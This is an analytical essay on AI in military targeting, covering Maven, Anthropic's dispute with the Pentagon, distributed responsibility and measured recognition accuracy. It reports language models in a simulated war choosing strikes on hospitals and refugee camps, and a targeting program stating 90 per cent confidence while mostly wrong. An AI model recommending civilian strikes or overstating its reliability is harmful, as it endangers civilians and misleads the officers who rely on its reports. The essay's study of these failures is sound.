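None of this would do much to control software such as Maven, which falls outside the experts' definition when an officer approves each strike. A requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike would have come closer, but RBC-Ukraine reports that the United States and Russia removed it from the draft. Even with that requirement, the text might not have applied to Maven, because it was about autonomous weapons. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI covers a broader subject, but it only arranged for governments to exchange views.

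A company that supplies the software can set its own limits. Anthropic, whose language model Claude was built into Maven, had worked with the Pentagon since 2025 but prohibited the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon insisted on permission to use them for "all lawful purposes".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He said that autonomous weapons might prove important for national defence, but that current AI models were too unreliable to run them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He also said that Anthropic had offered to help with research to make the models more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons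 without human involvement, but that it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for businesses linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued the government in March.

The Pentagon had a reasonable point about authority. Voters can remove a government that fights badly but not the head of a software company, and soldiers need to know their tools will work when they need them. The Pentagon's assurance about autonomous weapons was weaker. No treaty bans these weapons, and Directive 3000.09 lets officials approve them, so "all lawful purposes" would have included them. The department could also have changed its own policy at any time, but not a contract that Anthropic had signed.

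Anthropic was well placed to know how often its models fail, and a company may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. But it could do little to prevent that use by others. Within hours of the deadline, its competitor OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included the principle of human responsibility for the use of force. That principle leaves as much room for autonomous weapons as the promise Knighton made in London in June.

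Anthropic's rule against fully autonomous weapons also did not restrict decision support. The bombing of Iran began the day after the deadline, and Claude reportedly helped suggest targets. This did not breach the rule as long as officers approved the strikes, however little time they had to review each one.

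## The view that no single point of decision remains

Some scholars, mostly in anthropology, geography and international relations, argue that by the time an officer approves a strike, other people's labels, databases and software have largely determined the decision, and her approval is only one more contribution. They think a rule like Anthropic's rests on a misunderstanding of how armies now kill, because it assumes that approving a strike is the decision that matters most and that people must keep it for themselves.

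Several of them describe targeting as an assemblage, a term from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari for a set of unlike parts whose powers depend on their connections. A drone's camera can find a truck only with a program that someone trained to recognise trucks, and the program's label can lead to a death only if an office acts on such labels. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, borrows the phrase "cognitive assemblage" from the literary scholar Katherine Hayles to describe people and machines whose decisions continually affect one another. On this view, no single person's intentions explain the strike, though accepting this doesn't require believing that a camera has intentions.

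### Before the officer decides

Lucy Suchman's version of the argument starts with the data. Engineers call the labelled examples they use to train and test a program "ground truth". Suppose analysts have labelled 1,000 men as militants, but 100 of them are only relatives who often phoned militants. A program that reproduced every label would score 100 per cent on the test, and would then identify more men like those 100 as militants. Repeating the test would not reveal the mistake, because the test relies on the same wrong labels.

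Robert Work, who announced Project Maven as deputy defense secretary, said in 2021 that misidentification causes most unintended attacks, so the military has a moral duty to find out whether AI identifies targets better. Suchman replies in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* that such systems depend on the same ways of knowing that produced the human errors. Investigators on the ground could correct wrong labels afterwards, but they seldom get the chance. The journalist Azmat Khan studied more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths from air strikes between 2014 and 2018, and found that the military regularly failed to detect civilians or to investigate at the site. If an assessment misses a wrong label, that label can go into the next set of training data as a success.

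Whether someone counts as a target may also depend on a threshold score. If 1,000 people score above 90 and 5,000 score above 80, an army that lowers its threshold from 90 to 80 gains 4,000 targets, though none of those people has done anything new. In *The alibi of AI*, Downey (2025) argues that people who intervened in Israel's use of such thresholds in Gaza seem to have widened the category of targets instead of questioning it.

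Suchman is right that people create the categories and cut-offs, and in that sense data help to construct the targets they are supposed to find. But whether a particular man fired a rocket yesterday does not depend on anybody's categories. Without such facts, she could not criticise armies for identifying people wrongly.

The geographer Louise Amoore is more interested in what a program leaves out. Her 2020 book *Cloud Ethics* compares an algorithm to an aperture, which narrows a huge amount of material to a single output that someone can act on. Hours of drone video over a market might become one box around one truck, with a probability beside it. An officer looking at that box is likely to ask whether to hit the truck rather than what was going on in the market. A human analyst's one-page summary also leaves out nearly everything, but the officer can ask the analyst what else she noticed.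 A program built only to find vehicles has no record of the wedding party next to them.

Schwarz argues that the system also changes the person who uses it. One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army project meant to let tank crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they could by hand. The software produces a list of "objects of interest" and the crew chooses from it. An Army engineer compared it to an extra soldier in the tank. Schwarz thinks it does more than that, because the list directs the gunner's attention, its speed sets her pace, and over time she learns to think in the system's terms. The gunner could still look for something not on the list, but the Army wants the system so that she doesn't have to. How strongly such software shapes soldiers is an empirical question, and Schwarz's examples of habituation come mainly from civilian products such as digital assistants.

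In E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that small changes in practice alter the norms on the use of force, meaning standards of appropriate action, over years. An army automates one step, nothing terrible happens, and the reduced human role becomes normal. People could lose a great deal of control this way without anyone building a fully autonomous weapon or deciding that less control is acceptable.

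This is a reason to worry about the word "context-appropriate" in the UN experts' draft. If diplomats look at existing practice to decide what is appropriate, the armies that automated first will have set the standard. But practice can also become stricter. The Pentagon's 2022 programme to reduce civilian deaths added people whose job was to look for civilians near a target. The Trump administration later ended the programme. Standards can fall in the way Bode and Huelss describe, but whether they do depends partly on who is in government.

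### Necessary causes and sufficient sets

When many people and programs contribute to a strike, it is hard to say what caused it. In distributed causation, many contributions together produce a harm that none of them would have produced alone. Lawyers usually test whether a contribution was necessary by asking whether the harm would have happened without it.

That test can give absurd results. In a hypothetical case, a headquarters strikes any building that at least two of three sources rate as military. The sources are an old database entry, an analyst who studies satellite images, and a program that scores phone traffic. All three wrongly rate a building as military, and the strike kills a family. If any one source had been right, the other two would still have led to the strike. No single mistake was necessary, so by this test none of them caused the deaths.

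The legal scholar Richard Wright popularised a better test in the 1980s. Under this test, a contribution is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The analyst's rating and the database entry were together enough for the strike under the headquarters' rule, but the database entry alone would not have been. Her mistake therefore counts as a cause, and the other two mistakes do by the same reasoning.

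The result changes if the headquarters requires all three sources to agree. Each mistake was then necessary for the strike, because a correct rating from any one source would have saved the family. An army's approval rules thus affect how many of its staff can truthfully say the strike would have happened without them. If any reviewer can stop an attack, none of them has this excuse.

The sources must also be independent. If the analyst called the building military only because the database did, correcting the entry would have changed two of the three ratings, so the entry was necessary after all. The old entry for the school in Minab was probably necessary in this way, since it seems to have influenced the people who were supposed to check it.

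Software can hide how much analysts rely on one another's judgments. *Death by Data* (Fitzgerald, 2025) describes the media scholar Kenneth Werbin's research on American intelligence agencies whose internal social networks let analysts tag a person as a security risk. Several tags look like separate confirmations, even if the later analysts just followed the first, and eventually nobody can trace how the tag began.

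A drawback of Wright's test is that almost everyone passes it. The engineers who built the satellite also contributed a necessary element to a sufficient set. The test can show that someone contributed to a death, but deciding whether to blame her requires knowing what she knew and what she could have done. A careless analyst and one misled by a false report would both pass the test.

### Four kinds of opacity

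Investigators can apply either test only if they can find out what each part of the chain contributed, and opacity prevents this. In *How the machine 'thinks'*, an article on civilian systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three kinds of opacity: secrecy by companies or states, users' lack of technical knowledge, and the nature and scale of machine learning. Military targeting adds a fourth, because the relevant records are scattered across organisations.

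Engineers can do least about secrecy. Even if they built a perfect log of every step in the Minab strike, the Pentagon could still withhold it. Governments would have to change their classification rules, or legislators and courts would have to force them to release such records.

Lack of expertise is partly a matter of training. An officer who sees "87 per cent" beside a truck needs to know whether that number comes from tests in similar terrain or only measures how closely the pixels match the training images. Engineers can design a display that shows this. But Schwarz warns that the more complex a system is, the more its designers must simplify the display, and the more the display then influences the user. A clearer display can therefore make users feel better informed than they are.

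The complexity of learned models is harder to remove. Schwarz cites AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go. One of its programmers explained that his team created the data and the training method but had no control over the moves. No line of code contains the reason for a move, because the program's behaviour depends on a very large number of values adjusted during training. More capable systems also tend to be harder to understand.

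Better engineering can reduce this kind of opacity somewhat. Schwarz mentions a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from dogs but was really detecting snow in the background. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin had built the flawed program on purpose to test a method for explaining a classifier's predictions, and the method exposed the snow. Such methods can catch a crude error before anybody relies on the program. They are less helpful when a model combines thousands of weak clues about a person, because a faithful explanation might be too long for anyone to use.

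Scattered records are the problem engineers could do most to fix. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) quotes a Pentagon official who said that new software was generally incompatible with the existing system, and that each regional command had its own architecture and could develop its own tools. The 2019 remark about the Minab site never reached commanders for a similar reason. Engineers know how to link databases and how to record who changed an entry and when. The obstacles are mostly organisational, since somebody has to pay for the links, decide who may see what, and make one office responsible for acting on warnings, which could otherwise be widely seen and still go unanswered.

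### The moral crumple zone

When nobody can see the whole chain of decisions, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the disaster. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, a human operator may absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

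*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) begins with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the operators had reasoned from false information and managers had declined for weeks to shut the reactor down to fix a recurring problem with clogged filters.

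Thirty years later, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring computers. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings stopped producing enough lift. At the steepest angles, the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back on. All 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew the sensors could freeze and was replacing them, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

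Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company.

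Elish accepts that these operators made mistakes, but argues that their responsibility is out of proportion to their control. American aviation rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although computers now do most of the flying.

Blame sometimes falls on the machine rather than the operator. In the 1980s a software fault caused a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, to give several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because the technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A moral crumple zone is more likely to form when a disaster makes headlines at once and the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it.

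These cases are all civilian, but officers who approve a machine's recommendations are in a similar position. Downey calls the human in the loop an "alibi", because an army can point to that person to deny that machines do the killing. If a strike goes wrong, the army can also say that an officer approved it. A reviewer who spent 20 seconds on a name from Lavender's list would then have to answer for a score she could not examine and a pace her superiors had set.

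Military practice does not always follow this pattern. The Pentagon disciplined nobody after the 2021 Kabul strike. Secrecy probably protects operators to some extent, because journalists cannot easily blame a reviewer they cannot identify. The danger in war may therefore be that nobody is blamed.

### Ekelhof's pilot

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, thinks that much of this debate rests on a false picture of how armies worked before AI. She spoke to more than 50 targeting practitioners for research that the Dutch government commissioned. She gives an example in ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the organisation's law blog that expresses her own views. An F-16 pilot takes off on a cloudy night in heavy rain to bomb a military compound. The pilot has the coordinates, a description of the target and an estimate of the harm to civilians, but cannot see the compound. The aircraft's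 computer suggests when to release the bombs, she presses a switch, and satellite signals guide them down. She never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses whether the attack is lawful.

Ekelhof concludes that control was distributed among the people who set the objectives, developed and approved the target, estimated the harm and chose the weapon. An observer who looked only at the cockpit would conclude that humans had already lost control, even though no autonomous weapon was involved. The right question is whether the organisation as a whole exercised control.

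Armies deliberately distribute control. In a NATO campaign, the member states' representatives approve broad sets of targets before military planning begins. The commander turns their guidance into tasks, staff list targets that serve them, and each level limits what the next may choose. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that intelligence work makes up 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. This process gives many people a chance to catch a mistake, and a commander can give orders to all of them.

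Others extend the argument beyond the headquarters. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* imagines an autonomous weapon that kills six noncombatants, and objects to considering only the operator's control. It argues that the weapon's designers and the planner who authorised its use in that area also had control. An essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes human control as all the structures people create to manage the conduct of war. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, whom Downey cites as opponents of his view, argue that armies that rely more on AI will need human judgement more, because somebody still has to set the goals and the rules of engagement.

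This reply corrects the belief that a soldier used to see each enemy and decide whether to kill him. But the existence of a command structure does not show that it works. Intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders were all in place at Minab, and none of them stopped the school from being targeted. A chain of command protects civilians only if each person in it checks something independently. Ekelhof's pilot checks nothing and trusts her superiors, the aircraft's computer and the bomb. If her superiors trust a database in the same way, nobody in the chain has really checked the target.

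Bode and Huelss could also use the pilot as evidence for their argument. If the pilot's role counts as sufficient because it is routine, then practice has lowered the standard as they describe. Ekelhof can answer that she applies the standard to the organisation and does not claim that pressing a switch meets it. But outsiders would then have to assess an entire military organisation, which is much harder than assessing a pilot.

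Ekelhof agrees with much of what the assemblage theorists say. She writes that software that selects what data people see can be at least as influential as an autonomous weapon, and that a decision at one link almost always limits the decisions at others. She also warns that armies could lose control if they adopt such software carelessly. But they disagree about the remedy. Ekelhof thinks that armies can build a framework that keeps people in control. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, holds that distributed agency raises foundational challenges and that it is a mistake to treat it as a straightforward problem.

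### What is new

Killing at a distance, dividing the work and relying on sensors are all old practices. During the Vietnam War the United States dropped electronic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a North Vietnamese supply route, and sent bombers towards the signals. In 1969 General William Westmoreland predicted an automated battlefield within ten years. Ekelhof is right that AI did not end the age of individual decisions, which was over long before.

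Learned models change what happens when a commander asks for reasons. In the older chain, the commander could ask an analyst why she thought a compound was military. Her answer might be poor, but the commander could judge it and send her back to look again. If the rating comes from a learned model, there may be no reason that anyone can state. A language model will produce an explanation on request, but that explanation may not describe how the model arrived at the rating.

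Software can also spread an error more widely than one person can. An analyst who mistakes water tankers for fuel trucks affects the targets she is working on. If Maven's software makes the same mistake, it may do so in every headquarters that uses it, and people who compare notes will find the same identification on their screens. Armies have long shared databases and manuals, which can also spread errors, so this is a difference of degree, though a large one for a system with over 100,000 users.

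Commanders also have less authority than they did over the people who shape a decision to kill. A commander can train, question and discipline her staff, but a model's behaviour may depend on engineers at a private company, who owe her only what their contract requires. Palantir's position that it is not responsible for the data in Maven shows how dividing work between an army and its supplier can leave data unchecked.

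Software makes investigation easier in one respect. Investigators cannot recreate an analyst's state of mind on the morning of a strike, but they can rerun a model and change one input at a time to see which ones mattered. This would answer many questions about causation that human memory cannot, but only if armies keep the right version of the model and its input data, and let investigators use them.

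The claim that no single point of decision remains is persuasive if it means that no single decision explains a strike. But people still decide what score makes a person a target, how many targets to hit on the first day, and how old a record may be. These people often have more influence over who dies than the officer who approves the strike, yet a rule that only requires human approval does not restrict them.

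## Whether machines identify targets better than people

The claim that machines make fewer mistakes than people covers three tasks. Suppose a drone films a pickup on a village road. Someone or something has to recognise it as a pickup and not a tractor, work out whether the driver is a fighter, and judge whether destroying it would justify the expected harm to people in the houses nearby (proportionality). A program could be excellent at recognising pickups and useless at the other two tasks. Most published measurements concern the recognition of objects, few concern people's status, and hardly any concern proportionality.

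### Recognising objects

The most quoted figures come from tests described in a 2024 Bloomberg report. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the report, says analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects 84 per cent of the time, and Maven about 60 per cent. The Kyiv Independent says the objects were tanks and that Maven's score fell to 30 per cent in snow. Military Times puts the score below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

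These figures do not cover false alarms, so a program that called every vehicle a tank would score 100 per cent. Comparing Maven's 30 per cent with the analysts' 84 would also be unfair, because snow probably makes tanks harder for people to recognise too.

An Air Force test in 2021 showed that a targeting program can be highly confident when it is usually wrong, which is a worse problem than low accuracy alone. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One report, describes an experimental program that first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at a slant. Testers then gave it data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program identified targets correctly about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. An officer who believed that rating would expect 10 mistakes in 100 identifications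 and get about 75. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, blamed the training data.

Maven's accuracy has also depended on where it was used. Its first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials began in the Middle East, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was green. In Ukraine the algorithms could not recognise tanks in snow, or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. Detection scores of 10 to 30 per cent began to recover only after companies retrained the algorithms on new satellite images.

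Machines sometimes find things that people miss. Interviewed in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson describes an early trial in Somalia where the program's labels flickered so distractingly that analysts stopped using it. After a specialist helped them adjust it, the program detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen.

There appears to be no newer public comparison of Maven with human analysts. In 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which oversees part of Maven, said the delay between an object's appearance and its detection as a possible target had fallen by 80 per cent (Defense One, 2025). This does not show that the detections became more accurate.

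More recently, researchers outside the programme tested eight families of detection programs on video from military sites in France and Norway (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, 2026). The programs only had to find each object and label it "person" or "vehicle", and tanks and family cars both counted as vehicles. The best came close to 30 per cent average precision. This score combines how many objects a program finds with how many of its detections are right, so it is not comparable with Maven's 60 per cent. All the programs had learned from publicly available images, so the result is a good reason to train on military data, but it does not measure the performance of systems that armies have in service.

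### Why accuracy collapses in a new place

A program that seems to recognise vehicles may be recognising their surroundings, like the wolf-and-dog program that detected snow. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured this effect with radar, which armies use because it works at night and through cloud. The main dataset contains radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models in five kinds of surroundings. Shaya trained a network on images from two kinds of surroundings, where it identified 96.8 per cent of the vehicles in images held back from training. In the other three kinds, it identified 22.8 per cent, compared with the 2.5 per cent expected from guessing.

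Shaya blanked out the vehicles to find out what the network had learned. When the training and test images came from the same places, a network trained on these images still identified the right vehicle model 63.3 per cent of the time, which it could only have done from the background. In unfamiliar places the background made the network less accurate, and removing everything except the vehicle raised accuracy from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent. A network trained beforehand on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

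With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy also fell as the viewing angle moved further from the nearest angle in the training data, averaging 57 per cent at a difference of 15 degrees, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. The Air Force program in 2021 may have failed for the same reason.

Shaya's last experiment is the most worrying for targeting, because armies have many pictures of some vehicles and few of others. With a 45-degree gap between training and test angles, accuracy was 22.4 per cent when no vehicle model had training images at the test angle. When most models had such images, accuracy on the few without them was 9.0 per cent. The network labelled most images of those few as models it had been trained on from that angle. A program trained on many images of enemy vehicles might similarly label an unfamiliar civilian lorry as a rocket launcher.

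The losses are not always this large. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested programs that look for landmines in colour images. All of them did worse in new conditions, but the score of the steadiest fell only from 0.880 to 0.799, where 1 is perfect. Engineers can also adapt a program to a new area. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of 4 to 23 per cent over detectors trained only on the original area. But adaptation takes data and time, and an army has the least of both in the first days of a war in a new place.

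### Deception and programs that keep learning

Enemies also try to make recognition fail. Ihor Matviyuk runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and leaves the final decision to strike to an operator. He told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in massive offensives against unconcealed targets. Camouflage fools people too, but an analyst can start looking for a new trick the day they learn of it, while engineers may have to collect examples and retrain a program to recognize it.

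One response is to let the program learn during the war. Homeland Security News Wire distinguishes static systems, trained on a fixed set of data, from continual-learning systems, which keep updating after deployment. Testers can put a static system through known scenarios and tell commanders where it fails. If a weapon updates itself in the field, it attacks with software that differs from what they tested.

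The enemy can also influence what an adaptive weapon learns. If fighters carried ammunition in bread vans for a week, a weapon that learned from the fighting might start treating bread vans as targets, including those that carry only bread. The drones that reportedly attacked without human control in Ukraine did not learn from the fighting, so for now this risk concerns future weapons.

The failures in Ukraine show why armies want faster updates. Engineers can provide them without letting a weapon retrain itself, by retraining the model, testing it on examples that were not used to train it, and then releasing it. Defense One reports that American troops were already building models in the field in 2025, using data from drones and hand-held sensors. Each new version needs its own test, and armies will be under the most pressure to skip it when the old version is failing.

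### Inferring who is a fighter

Aerial images don't show whether a man belongs to an armed group unless he wears its uniform or carries its weapons, and sometimes not even then. Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said at the Council on Foreign Relations that it is difficult to distinguish a combatant from a noncombatant. Software that attempts this has to infer a person's status from indirect signs, such as whom he phones and where he travels.

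Even a program that classifies nearly everyone correctly can produce a list made up mostly of civilians. Suppose 1 per cent of a territory's million adults are fighters, and the program flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians. Its list would contain 9,000 fighters and 49,500 civilians.

| | Fighters | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| In the territory | 10,000 | 990,000 |
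| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 |

The classifier's makers could truthfully say that it labels about 95 per cent of the population correctly, but only 15 per cent of the 58,500 people it flags are fighters. Civilians outnumber fighters by 99 to 1, so it flags more civilians than fighters even though it flags most fighters and only a small share of civilians. For nine in ten of the flagged people to be fighters, it could wrongly flag only about 0.1 per cent of civilians, a fiftieth of its actual rate.

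The same classifier would do well in a training camp where 900 of 1,000 people are fighters, flagging 810 fighters and 5 civilians. A single accuracy figure therefore doesn't show how likely a flagged person is to be a fighter unless the share of fighters among the people the program examines is also known.

A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first's. If it had the same error rates, both checks would flag 8,100 fighters and 2,475 civilians, so 77 per cent of the people on the list would be fighters.

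A human analyst who wrongly suspected 5 per cent of civilians would also produce a list full of innocent people, but she could not examine a million people. Machines make it practical to search an entire population, where fighters are the smallest share and false alarms are most numerous.

In 2015 The Intercept published slides, leaked by Edward Snowden, about a US National Security Agency programme called SKYNET. The programme searched the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan for people whose travel and calls resembled those of al-Qaeda couriers. At a setting that missed half of the known couriers, one version wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of other people, which would be 99,000 people out of 55 million. The best version's rate of 0.008 per cent would still mean 4,400. The agency had only a handful of known couriers to test against, so the share of couriers it would miss was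 very uncertain.

Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, had one of the highest scores. His travel and contacts resembled a courier's because he had interviewed al-Qaeda's leaders as a reporter. The slides do not show that the United States killed anyone because of a SKYNET score, or that it put high scorers on a list of targets. An agency can tolerate many false alarms when it uses the scores to decide whom to investigate further, but the scores would be indefensible as the only grounds for a strike.

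### Judging what an attack is worth

Language models are now used close to decisions about proportionality. Military Times reports that Claude, inside Maven, drafts a legal justification for each strike. Such a justification can be fluent even if the judgement behind it is unsound.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) is the closest thing to a test of this question. It used three general-purpose language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, to simulate an air war. In each of the 90 simulations, a single model controlled six invented countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the strike options were against civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five were against dual-use targets, such as a bridge or a power station, which serve both civilians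 and armed forces.

| Result | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Average civilian-target strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Average dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Drinkall also used past attacks to estimate the civilian deaths from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A planning staff that consulted a model throughout a crisis might therefore get more dangerous advice as the crisis went on.

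Six countries with three actions each over 14 turns can take 252 actions, so even Llama's average of 3.47 is under 1.5 per cent of the possible total. That is still alarming when the action is bombing a hospital. But half of the 30 available actions were strikes, which Drinkall accepts may have encouraged aggression. Companies have also since replaced all three models with more capable ones. Nobody gave human officers the same menu, so the study cannot show whether people would have done better.

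Drinkall's study also tests distinction more than proportionality. Bombing a refugee camp is wrong because the camp is civilian, regardless of the military advantage. The dual-use strikes raise questions of proportionality, but Drinkall did not specify how much military advantage each would bring, so nobody can say which were excessive.

Breaking Defense reported that in a US Air Force exercise, AI tools produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Not all of the AI's plans would have worked, and someone would have had to spend some of the time saved finding the bad ones.

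### How people get it wrong

The best public evidence on human error comes from the Pentagon's assessments of strikes in Iraq and Syria, which The New York Times obtained and Khan (2021) studied. The Times also visited about 100 of the places American forces had bombed.

According to the Pentagon's records, mistaking civilians for fighters contributed to 4 per cent of cases. But at the sites the reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents and nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Failing to notice civilians contributed to nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries at those sites. Some strikes involved more than one kind of mistake.

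Khan found that many of the misidentifications resulted from confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes. Soldiers mistook rescuers running towards a bombed building for fighters, and men riding motorcycles "in formation" for the start of an attack. These mistakes happened as often in strikes planned far in advance as in hurried ones, which is some evidence that fear and lack of time don't explain them all.

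People have also misjudged proportionality, sometimes when using computer models. Before a strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in 2015, specialists changed their choice of munitions until their model predicted no civilian deaths. The strike set off explosives in the factory, killing as many as 70 people.

A machine might have prevented some of these deaths. In Ramadi in 2015, analysts watching grainy video saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building. Reviewers with a larger screen later concluded that the object was a child, who had died in the strike. Software that examined every frame might have raised that possibility in time. But software could not have helped much at Tokhar in Syria, where more than 120 villagers died in houses where they had taken shelter for the night, because no overhead camera could see them. Someone needed to know that families gathered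 under one roof when the fighting came close. Software trained on the analysts' own labels might also have learned to make the mistake about the motorcycles.

The files show how people err, but not how often. American forces carried out more than 50,000 air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan over about five years, and the newspaper obtained 216 cases that the Pentagon had accepted as credible. The error rate implied by these figures, 0.4 per cent, would be much too low. The numbers cover different places and periods, the newspaper received fewer than half of the assessments, and the Pentagon rejected cases that were real. After reviewing 82 seconds of video, it dismissed the case of a strike that killed 16 civilians in Mosul, and it admitted the deaths more than three years later.

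### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would give the same cases, information and time to analysts alone, a machine alone, and analysts using the machine. The cases would include unfamiliar terrain, bad weather and decoys, and civilians would appear as often as they do where the machine would be used. Testers would count both missed targets and false alarms, and check the answers against independently established facts.

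Such a test is feasible for objects, because an army can park tanks, lorries and decoys on a training range and know which is which. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team nevertheless struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for humans. The team also argued that the comparison was unfair, because the machine can search far more ground than people can and pass what it finds to them for checking. The argument is reasonable, since a program that finds 60 per cent of the tanks in an area that nobody would otherwise have searched is useful, provided that somebody checks its false alarms. That is a reason to also test analysts and the machine working together.

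According to MeriTalk, by 2025 the NGA had written formal criteria for the accuracy of imagery models and had accredited two. The Department of War's inspector general has evaluated the agency's work on Maven, but the final report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, is classified. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew that a program failed in snow would exploit that weakness. But it also prevents the public from checking the government's claims that these systems are precise.

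Armies usually lack the facts needed to test how well a classifier identifies fighters. An army could run one on old cases without acting on its answers, but to check those answers it would have to find out who had really been a fighter. It seldom learns this about the people it kills, and almost never about those it leaves alone.

Judging proportionality means deciding how many civilian deaths destroying a radar, for example, would justify, and no measurement can settle that. But testers could check the forecasts behind that judgement by comparing the number of deaths that officers or a program predicted with the number of people who died. Someone would have to count the dead, and military investigators had visited the site in only one of the 1,311 assessments that Khan studied.

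## Whether human review catches the machine's errors

An army can use an inaccurate program fairly safely if somebody catches its mistakes before a strike. Supporters of human control and governments that promise a person will approve every strike count on this. But the approval protects very little if the person nearly always agrees with the machine.

Suppose software labels a pickup on a village road as a rocket launcher, and an officer must accept or reject the label. To catch an error, she needs time to check the label, information that did not come from the software, and enough skill to tell a launcher from a load of irrigation pipes. She also needs the authority to refuse, which a "reject" button alone does not give her. If her commander counts approved targets and makes her justify every refusal, she will probably refuse less often.

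Time is especially short in air combat. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a fighter pilot who supervises armed drones while flying her own aircraft. If the drones' software sends her a list of targets, she might not notice in the rush that one of them is a civilian aircraft. But a reviewer with plenty of time can also miss an error if she has only the data the machine used.

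### Why a second look may find nothing

Suppose a machine proposes 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. If a reviewer checks each target against her own sources and catches 80 per cent of the errors, 2 wrong targets remain. If she works from the same faulty record as the machine and catches 10 per cent, 9 remain. At the same rates, 1,000 proposed targets would lead to 20 wrongful strikes in the first case and 90 in the second.

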